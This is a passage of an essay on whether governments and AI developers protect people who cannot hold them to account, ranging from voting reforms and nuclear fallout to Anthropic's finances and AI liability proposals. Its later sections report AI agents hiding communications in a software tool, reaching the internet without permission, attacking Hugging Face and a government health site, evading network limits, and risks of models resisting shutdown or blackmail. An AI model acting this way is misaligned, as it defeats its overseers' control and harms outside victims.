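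Clarke and Stone's correction may be too severe because they also replaced the leftover part of national income with actual income, which mattered more for the savings rate than the change to democracy did. If large coalitions make countries richer, as the theory predicts, comparing only equally rich countries hides part of the good those coalitions do. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors made a similar point about democracy, which they think is partly a result of coalition size. Clarke and Stone reply that the group claimed in its book to show an effect of coalition size after allowing for democracy, but used a method that could not show one.

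### Where the dispute stands

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), they ran new tests without residualization, controlling for elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of them it explained more of the differences between countries than the other elements of democracy did.

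Both sides now agree on how to control for democracy, but the answer still depends on which features of democracy count as part of coalition size. That is hard to decide because nobody counted the supporters each leader needed. The original measure of the winning coalition (W) gives a country one point for each of four features: the regime is not military, the leader did not inherit power or win a rigged election, the top job is open to outsiders, and parties compete. A dictator who needs 50 supporters can get the same score as one who needs 5,000. The measure of the selectorate (S) has only three values. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, found that W was larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 cases, which is impossible by definition.

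A different measure can change the result. When Clarke and Stone used another researcher's data for the ratio of W to S, they found two results that supported the theory, ten that contradicted it and 17 that could be due to chance.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, tried to improve the measurement by building a new version of W from the V-Dem project's data on political institutions. They compared it with eight widely used measures of regime type across 30 outcomes that reflect what governments provide. For each pair of measures, they tested which predicted the outcomes more accurately, with a penalty for complexity, and whether the difference was too large to be luck. The new measure generally did better, even among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. That is encouraging for the theory, because a measure that only separated democracies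 from dictatorships would be little use within either group. But better prediction does not show that coalition size causes the outcomes, and two of the theory's inventors designed the measure.

In *Political Life Cycles*, the same researchers (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita) also tested predictions that the book did not make. They found that leaders provide fewer public goods and less freedom the longer they stay in power, while private benefits make up a growing share of what they hand out. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) describes newer data on which social groups actually supported each regime between 1789 and 2020. Regimes with larger and more varied coalitions lasted longer, but this does not show that they protected people better.

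Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the core assumptions of selectorate theory do not clearly predict more public goods when coalitions grow. Leaders may instead provide club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude everyone outside it, such as a sea wall around the towns that voted for the government. On this view, a larger coalition protects more people because more people belong to it, and outsiders gain nothing.

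The statistics are therefore weak evidence that the number of supporters matters apart from the rest of democracy. This distinction matters most in countries without competitive elections. A one-party state could protect its people better by widening its ruling circle if the number of supporters is what matters, but not if the protection comes from free newspapers and courts. Evidence for the broader claim that democracies serve ordinary people better is also mixed. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, notes that some studies found higher government spending after countries became democratic, while others found no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies.

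### When American women gained the vote

Comparing countries is difficult because a democracy and a dictatorship differ in many ways. It is easier to compare one place before and after more of its people gained the vote. American women won the vote in different states at different times between 1869 and 1920, when a constitutional amendment extended it to the whole country. If women's votes changed what governments did, each state's policies should have changed soon after women there could vote.

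*Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) found that American governments protected children's health better after women gained the vote. Legislators began voting differently almost immediately, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, at a time when scientists had only recently learned that bacteria cause disease. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths declined only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent.

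That last detail counts against the most obvious alternative explanation, that states giving women the vote were simply getting richer or more progressive, because general progress should have reduced deaths from other causes too. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an early draft of the study, reports two more checks. Child deaths had not begun to change just before the suffrage laws, and the effect was no different in states where the constitutional amendment imposed women's suffrage.

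Women's suffrage changed who voted as well as how many people voted. Women seem to have cared more than men about children's health, so doubling the electorate by adding more men might have helped children much less. Children still had no vote, but they benefited because the new voters cared about them. This suggests that people with no say, including future generations, can benefit when someone who cares about them gets a vote.

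Politicians' fear of how women, who had just won the vote, would use it may have mattered as much as how they did use it. In 1921, before anyone knew how women would vote, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for maternal and infant health programmes. Congress let the funding lapse in 1929, perhaps because politicians had learned by then that women did not vote as a bloc and would not punish them for ending it.

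### Voting machines in Brazil

Brazil changed who had an effective vote without changing anyone's legal rights. In the early 1990s, 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, but voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot that had only written instructions. In 1998, São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Officials discarded a huge number of blank or mistaken ballots, and most of the voters who cast them were probably poor and had little education.

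The government then introduced electronic machines, mainly to make counting faster. A voter typed a number on a keypad like a telephone's, saw the candidate's photograph, and confirmed the choice. If the number was wrong, the machine displayed a warning. The government did not have enough machines for everyone in 1998, so it gave them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters.

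Fujiwara compared towns just above and just below the voter cutoff for using voting machines, a design called regression discontinuity. A town with 41,000 voters should be much like one with 40,000, apart from its voting method. He found that the machines increased valid votes for state legislators by more than 10% of turnout. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained votes.

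State governments, not towns, made the spending decisions Fujiwara wanted to study, so he needed a second comparison. The whole country used paper ballots in 1994 and machines in 2002, but states switched at different speeds, depending on how many of their voters lived in larger towns.

| State | Voters who switched to machines between 1994 and 1998 | Voters who switched between 1998 and 2002 |
|---|---|---|
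| Mostly large towns | 80% | 20% |
| Mostly small towns | 30% | 70% |

If the machines affected health policy, health spending should have grown faster in the first state during the first period and faster in the second state during the second. Fujiwara found this reversal in health spending, prenatal care and birthweight. Rising incomes or a more energetic health minister in one state would be unlikely to produce a reversal that coincided with the changes in the elections.

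He estimates that giving about a tenth of voters an effective vote raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, increasing health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of their babies weighing under 2,500 grams fell by half a point, about 7% of the average. Neither measure changed for more educated mothers, who already knew how to fill in a ballot and relied less on public clinics.

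*Free or fair elections?* reports that the machines also prevented officials from adding false votes during the count, while making it relatively more attractive to cheat by voting more than once. Some of the effect might therefore come from changes in fraud. But honest counting also makes politicians answer to voters, so this would change the explanation more than the general conclusion. Together, the Brazilian and American studies support the political argument much better than the comparisons between countries do.

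### People on the other side of a border

Suppose a town can treat its sewage for $10 million and prevent $30 million of damage along the river. If $24 million of that damage would fall on people in its own county, the county government has a good reason to pay for treatment. If the town is near the point where the river leaves the county, and only $3 million would fall on county residents, the government does better to leave the sewage untreated. The people downstream would be willing to pay for treatment, but they can't vote in the county.

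*International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman, 2002) found more pollution at monitoring stations just upstream of an international border than at similar stations elsewhere, except within the European Union. The study used United Nations measurements of the oxygen that bacteria consume as they break down sewage and other organic waste. The EU may be an exception because its shared laws and institutions give neighbours some of the influence they would otherwise lack as foreigners, although EU countries also differ from others in wealth and history.

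Cities and factories might also be near borders for reasons unrelated to politics. To account for this, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, studied Brazilian counties whose boundaries changed as the government created new ones. The same stretch of river could be in the middle of a county one year and beside a border a few years later. Using about 9,000 measurements from 321 stations, they found that pollution rose as a river approached the border where it left a county, and rose most steeply over the last few kilometres. Yet creating more counties did not clearly make rivers dirtier overall, apparently because smaller governments also did some things better. Smaller governments can therefore help their own residents while harming people just across the border.

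Air pollution in the United States follows a similar pattern. In *Gone with the Wind*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) compared the locations of major air polluters with those of other industrial plants, which also benefit from good roads and cheap land but whose location depends less on the wind. The air polluters were more likely to be near a state's downwind border, especially if their emissions were toxic. Pollution released there tends to blow towards people who cannot vote in that state's elections. States may have encouraged this by granting permits more readily near those borders, or companies may have chosen places where they expected fewer complaints.

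These studies come closest to isolating what happens when decision-makers do not answer to the people they harm, because the governments were mostly elected and the people on both sides of a border often had similar incomes and the same national laws. Governments still protected their own residents better. Foreigners exposed to AI risks are in much the same position as the people downstream.

### Deaths in natural disasters

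Disasters are a harder test than sewage, because a government has to prepare for something that may not happen for years. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. For a country of 100 million people, raising income per person from $2,000 to $14,000 would reduce the expected toll from 944 deaths a year to 180. Democracies, and countries with better institutions in general, also had fewer deaths.

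This study also compares countries, so it has some of the weaknesses that Clarke and Stone found in the book. Democracies may be better at preventing deaths for reasons other than elections. But if the records are dishonest, the true difference is probably larger than the recorded one, because dictatorships can hide deaths more easily. For many years, China concealed the scale of the 1975 Banqiao dam collapse, which killed tens of thousands of people.

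Leaders in democracies also have more to fear from a high death toll. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found that disasters with many deaths shorten a leader's time in office where staying in power requires the support of many people, but make little difference where it requires the support of only a few. Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar in May 2008. The ruling generals at first obstructed foreign aid, held a referendum on a new constitution in most of the country eight days after the storm, and stayed in power.

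This is consistent with the finding that American voters ignore spending on preparedness, because voters can fail to notice a flood wall and still punish a president when thousands drown. A leader therefore has a reason to build the wall if she expects a flood before the next election, but much less reason if she thinks the flood will probably come in someone else's term.

How often disasters happen should therefore matter as much as who votes. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, found that earthquakes kill fewer people in countries that have them more often, because governments there benefit more from enforcing building rules. At any given level of earthquake risk, more people died where governments had weaker reasons to provide public goods, such as in corrupt countries. A government preparing for a disaster that has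 never happened may have good incentives, but it lacks the regular experience that also reduces deaths.

### Nuclear testing

Nuclear tests are a closer comparison with AI in several ways. The technology was new, a few officials controlled it, governments feared that rivals would get ahead, and most of the people in danger could not judge the risk for themselves. The United States, a democracy, and the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, both exposed people downwind of their tests to fallout.

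| Test site | Who lived downwind | What say they had |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, 1946–1958 | Pacific islanders under American administration | No vote in American elections, but a right to petition the United Nations |
| Nevada, 1951–1962 for tests above ground | Ranchers, Native Americans and small towns, mainly in Nevada and Utah | Votes, but in two states with about 0.6% of the population |
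| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, 1949–1989 | Kazakh and Russian villagers and townspeople | No competitive elections until 1989 |

The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. Their total power was roughly 100 times that of its above-ground tests in Nevada. The largest, Castle Bravo, went off on 1 March 1954. Forecasters had reported a few hours earlier that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and ash fell on the people of Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles away. The military first evacuated 28 American servicemen from a neighbouring atoll. It evacuated the islanders about two days after the explosion, when many already had radiation sickness.

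That April, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to have the tests stopped, or at least made safer. The United States tested dozens more weapons in the Marshall Islands. In 1957 it returned the islanders to Rongelap, where the soil and food were still radioactive. Doctors from Brookhaven National Laboratory, who monitored the islanders' health, wrote that the islanders' presence would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The islanders left again in 1985, on a Greenpeace ship.

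People living near the Nevada nuclear test site could vote, but this helped them less than one might expect. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, tried to avoid days when the wind blew towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles, so more fallout landed on thinly populated country to the north and east. It told residents in a 1957 booklet, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." When ranchers lost thousands of sheep after tests in 1953, the commission denied responsibility and won the lawsuit. It was 1990 before Congress agreed to compensate people who had developed cancer.

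The commission's failure to warn families about contaminated milk is better evidence that officials underweighted the harm than its choice of remote sites. An impartial planner who had to test weapons would also do it where few people live, and people in Utah shared in whatever protection the weapons gave the country. Radioactive iodine from the tests settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, so families could have avoided most of the danger by using powdered or stored milk for a few weeks. The commission did not tell them this, although it gave Kodak advance information about tests so that fallout would not spoil its film. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer across the country.

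The commission had almost nothing to lose by warning people about milk except public support. Accountability may even have made it more secretive, because it had reason to fear what voters would do if they knew. Only voters who learn of a danger can punish officials for it, and here the officials controlled most of the information.

Soviet officials were even more careless. They did not warn or evacuate the villages downwind of their first nuclear test in August 1949. In 1957 they opened a clinic in the city of Semipalatinsk to study how radiation affected local people, and disguised it as a centre for treating brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. The government carried out 456 tests at the site over forty years.

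Testing stopped soon after residents gained a say in government. In February 1989, shortly before the first competitive Soviet elections in decades, gas leaked from two underground tests. Olzhas Suleimenov, a poet running for the new parliament, went on live television and called for a protest. His movement gathered more than a million signatures, and the government cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned for that year. The last test at the site was in October 1989. The Cold War was also ending, so the protests were not the only reason testing stopped.

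In the United States, above-ground testing became a national issue once people outside Nevada and Utah realised that they were exposed too. The Bravo test had also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died, which made fallout front-page news. Scientists then found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth far from any test site. In 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Fear of nuclear war and better relations with Moscow also contributed, but the timing fits the argument that governments protect people better when they answer to more of those at risk. France, also a democracy, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere over Polynesia until 1974.

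### From frequent harms to unprecedented ones

The best evidence that accountability protects people comes from harms that happened constantly. Mothers in 1910 knew children who had died of diarrhoea, and Brazilian women without a clinic were aware of the care they lacked. The remedies worked within a few years, soon enough for voters to notice before the next election. Similarly, governments that answer to the victims of AI harms will probably do more to protect them when the harms are frequent and the victims can tell what happened to them, as with fraud using cloned voices.

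Voters have much less evidence for judging how well a government prevents rare disasters. Suppose one government allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another spends heavily to reduce it to 0.5%. The careless government has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, and the careful one has about a 95% chance. Voters comparing the two records would most likely find that neither government had a catastrophe and that the careful one had charged them more.

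Fallout lies between these cases, since its victims could not see it and often became ill decades later. Voting did little to protect them until scientists measured the contamination and published the results. For an AI danger that has not yet caused a disaster, the equivalents would be independent tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and staff who are free to speak. These can alert voters before anyone dies, but only if voters believe them, and that will be harder than believing a radiation measurement because experts disagree about the size of the danger.

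## What AI developers stand to lose and how they have acted

Oil producers and nuclear operators have had accidents for decades, so researchers can see how they responded when the law changed. Frontier AI developers have had only a few years of lawsuits and one very bad summer. But anyone can now add up what Anthropic could lose, because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

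### What Anthropic could lose

An American harmed by an AI product can already sue the developer. To win a negligence claim, she has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. If the system counts as a product, she can also argue that it was defective or came with poor warnings. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts expect gaps in the law on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They expect liability to be unclear when a user deliberately told the agent to do wrong, several parties had modified a freely available model, or nobody intended the harm.

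Lawsuits have already cost developers large sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Developers stand to lose less from fines. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's sales at $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, so its maximum fine under the Act would be about $1.05 billion, compared with $138 million on its 2025 sales of $4.6 billion. California's transparency statute allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

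If a court awarded more than that, Anthropic could draw on the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June, plus what it has raised since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's own proceeds from the share sale at $79.4 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports a separate private sale of $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion if Anthropic has spent nothing since June.

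Anthropic's owners have far more at stake. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

| What Anthropic or its owners could lose | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest California fine for one violation | $1 million | 0.0001% |
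| Largest EU fine | $1.05 billion | 0.1% |
| The settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 0.15% |
| All its cash and short-term investments | $237 billion | 24% |
| The whole value of its shares | $1,750 billion | 175% |

The fines would be very small compared with the harm from a disaster of that size. Only the value of Anthropic's shares is on the same scale as that harm, so whether the company has enough to lose depends mostly on whether a disaster would destroy that value.

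Victims could not collect the value of the shares, and they might have to split the cash with other creditors. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion, most of it non-cancellable, under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years. If the suppliers claimed all of that and ranked equally with victims owed $1 trillion, the victims would get about 16 cents on the dollar. The suppliers could rent the computers to someone else, so their claim would probably be smaller.

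Insurance is unlikely to cover the difference. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them an optional exclusion for harm from generative AI. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

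Customers can also leave, but they do so mostly over poor performance. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth to rivals' better models and to complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, neither of which has much to do with danger to outsiders.

### A chatbot company that ran out of money

A smaller developer may have little to lose, as the case of Character.AI shows. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Parents in several states then sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children and led some of them to take their own lives. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s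 assets* (2026).

Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that Character.ai estimated in court papers that its assets and its debts were each between $50 million and $100 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.ai's technology, a little more than the startup loses in two months. The company hopes the bankruptcy court will settle all remaining claims together, including those of state governments. Kentucky alleges that the company's chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania alleges that one posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

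Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff and might have failed without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy can't simply be blamed on them. The families who sued early were fairly lucky, because several had also sued Google, which joined Character.AI in settling their cases early in 2026. Anyone with a later claim against Character.AI alone will have to share what is left of its assets.

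The people who ran the company have lost much less than it has. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its two founders in 2024, and Disney has since hired the company's former chief executive and several of its engineers. These hires don't suggest that they did anything improper, but they mean that a talented founder can expect a good job whatever happens to the company. This weakens the threat of bankruptcy for the people who decide how careful to be.

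Character.AI is therefore a fair example of a developer that may not be able to pay, but its case does not show that having little to lose made it careless. It restricted what minors could do on the app after the families' allegations became public, so the threat of lawsuits may have worked, but too late to help those families.

### What Anthropic told investors

In Anthropic's October filing, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also admits models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how much the tests can show.

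These warnings are weaker evidence of concern than they seem. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its filing, so Anthropic had a selfish reason to mention every risk. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic describes safety work as expensive, with unclear returns, but doesn't say how much it spends. Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Nobody can say whether 6% is too low without knowing what the other 94% earned and what more safety research would have achieved.

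In the filing, Anthropic warns that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety and cannot protect its share price just by being careful itself.

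### The case that existing costs are enough

One view is that developers already have plenty to lose and that new liability laws would mainly slow them down. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, point out that AI companies are not exempt from existing law. The statute that protects social media companies from lawsuits over their users' posts probably does not cover what a chatbot writes. Courts are already hearing defamation and wrongful death claims. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel that Keith describes, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

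Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that stricter liability would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products while foreign rivals moved ahead. Some industry leaders accept a national law but want a light one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA, led by Matt Schruers, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but the concern about delay is reasonable, because slower adoption can hurt people who own no shares in the developer.

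The best argument that AI developers have enough reason to take these risks seriously is that a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to society. If the disaster would certainly wipe out Anthropic's owners, the safeguard is worth one percentage point of the company's value to them, or $17.5 billion, so they should want even more safety than society does. They would still value it at $10 billion or more if they saw at least a 57% chance that the disaster would ruin them. The seven founders have the same incentive, since together they own about 10% of the company, an average of $21 billion each.

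But if investigators had only a 1 in 10 chance of tracing the disaster to Anthropic, the safeguard would be worth $1.75 billion to Anthropic's owners, and they would refuse to pay $5 billion for it. A high share price also makes delay expensive. If two months of extra testing let a rival take 2% of Anthropic's value, its owners would lose $35 billion. Most of that would be a gain for the rival's owners rather than a loss to society, so the public might well want the tests when Anthropic's shareholders did not.

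A developer's share price does not discourage it from risking human extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. Investors who expect to die in an extinction have no financial reason to pay less for the shares because of that risk, so the price reflects only the futures in which they survive.

So far, investors have not punished developers much for accidents. They bought Anthropic's shares after months in which the leading companies' agents had repeatedly broken out of test environments. Investors can react strongly to other news. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026. But the AI accidents did little financial damage, and investors might react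 very differently to a worse one.

### Accidents, delays and broken promises

A company that cared only about its own losses would still act safely in many cases. To judge what each episode of 2026 shows about underweighting, we therefore need to ask whether such a company would have acted differently.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents grew out of a training run between May and July. In the account Keith reports, the agents used a tool for downloading software as a message board to share information, got onto the internet without permission, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI called it the most severe activity of this kind it had identified from its models.

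Containing agents mainly protects outsiders, so a company that ignored outsiders would spend too little on it. But this accident also hurt OpenAI, leading to a Senate hearing, a bill that would send executives to prison, and weeks of interrupted training. Even a selfish company would have watched its agents more closely if it had understood what they could do, so OpenAI seems more likely to have misjudged the probability of an accident than to have underweighted the harm to outsiders. That explanation would be less convincing if OpenAI had an earlier warning. In May, hundreds of malicious packages had flooded RubyGems, a software registry, and independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

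The Australian case is more worrying. OpenAI's agents also gained access to a government website with health information, part of the country's Medicare system, and OpenAI reported this only months later. Prompt reporting helps the victim but embarrasses the developer, so a company that counted only its own losses would delay it. OpenAI may instead have discovered the intrusion late, while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. To tell which happened, we would need to know when its staff first learned of the intrusion.

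Contracts also show who a developer thinks should pay for its AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright describes new terms from a large AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for them. Software companies have long used such terms, and they make some sense when the customer decides what the AI may do. But a small business usually has less money than the provider, so an injured outsider would be less likely to be compensated if a court held only the customer responsible.

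In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place for more powerful models. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A selfish company would drop the promise because it might be expensive to keep, but an altruistic one might also drop it because stopping alone would leave development to less careful rivals. It is hard to tell which motive explains the change, particularly because the new policy keeps the promise only when Anthropic has a significant lead, which is when pausing would harm Anthropic least.

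The developers' pauses in training are only weak evidence that they give enough weight to risks borne by others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI stopped training again in September after an agent got around its network restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had just learned that they could not control their agents, and another attack could have led to lawsuits, prosecutions or a shutdown ordered by the government, so a selfish company would have paused too.

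Short pauses may also be fairly cheap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing in that time, it would have lost about $3.9 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate, or 0.2% of the company's value in November. A pause that let a rival get ahead permanently would cost much more.

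OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users would set, so it would have harmed paying customers as well as other people, and any company that wanted to keep its customers would have hesitated to release it.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Altman promised to match it. A company takes some risk by letting outsiders in, since they may find something embarrassing. Mowshowitz reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. One would expect this from a selfish company, but also from a well-meaning one that saw the race as a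 collective action problem.

Two months later, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary", and would not give in to business pressure. This promise has no exception for rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with the February policy or with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Making it required no sacrifice, but the public will be able to see whether he keeps it.

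Employees have also called for restraint, and their appeals are a little more persuasive than their employers' because employees risk their own jobs and shares. An appeal still requires much less sacrifice than a delay, and the companies kept releasing new models while their researchers and chief executives called for a slowdown.

The clearest evidence against underweighting would be a developer holding back a model its customers wanted, because it endangered other people, even though nobody could have traced the harm to the developer and a rival was free to sell something similar. None of the 2026 episodes fits that description, but an older one comes closer. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by its own account held it back for fear of setting off a race. It had little legal reason to wait and gave up a chance to be first.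 OpenAI's late report about Australia may be the closest thing to evidence that developers do underweight such risks.

### Ways of making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should be strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Because courts could not collect damages after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, he also wants them to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had taken an uninsurable risk.

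Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion more damage than the developer could pay for. The average unpaid damage is $10 million. To charge the developer that much on average, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages it awards for the smaller accident. The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of case Weil has in mind, because it did modest harm but revealed a failure of control that could have done much more.

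American courts would probably not allow it at present. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the ordinary damages, which in this example would limit them to $90 million. A jury would also have to estimate how likely a disaster is, which experts disagree about. And a developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents without making a large one less likely, so courts would have to award them only where the same precautions reduce the risk of both kinds of accident.

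Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, instead proposes making the other frontier developers pay what the responsible company cannot. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of damage and paid $237 billion, the others would owe the remaining $763 billion, divided according to how risky each one was. A company with a 30% share would owe $229 billion. If it thought Anthropic had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster in a given year, its expected loss for that year would be $2.3 billion, which would give it a strong reason to inspect Anthropic and to share its own safety research.

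Friedman considers whether a company might become more reckless if it knew that its rivals would pay. His main answer is that they should pay nothing until the company has run out of money, so it would have as much to lose as before. He is not sure that this is best, because bankruptcy might put the company's models in worse hands. If rivals instead began paying at a fixed threshold, the company could stay in business, and their payments would be treated as loans that it had to repay.

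The scheme has a weakness in how it measures risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care. A company that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share, though it would still gain from being less likely to cause a disaster itself. The other companies might also be unable to pay for a disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Rivals who monitor one another's safety could also use this to restrict competition. Friedman would exempt them from antitrust law, but Senator Josh Hawley, one of the strongest supporters of liability for AI companies, flatly opposes such an exemption.

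The experts on Keith's panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. But insurers have no accident record from which to price an AI catastrophe, and Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover one. Requiring developers to buy cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban. The law could require a smaller amount of cover, but the largest harms would still fall on whoever bears them now.

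Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. A developer, or a fund for victims, would sell bonds to investors who would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. On $10 billion of bonds with a 1% chance of disaster each year, investors would want at least $100 million a year in extra interest. If independent tests convinced them that the chance was only 0.5%, the developer could save $50 million a year, so it would gain from being demonstrably safe. But the market for these bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, is worth well under $100 billion, less than a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. An AI disaster is also much harder to define in a contract than a wind speed, because its cause may be in dispute for years.

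### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made several liability proposals, but none has become law. Hawley's AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it includes strict liability and would bar the enforcement of contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The limit on contract terms might stop providers from shifting the cost of accidents to their customers.

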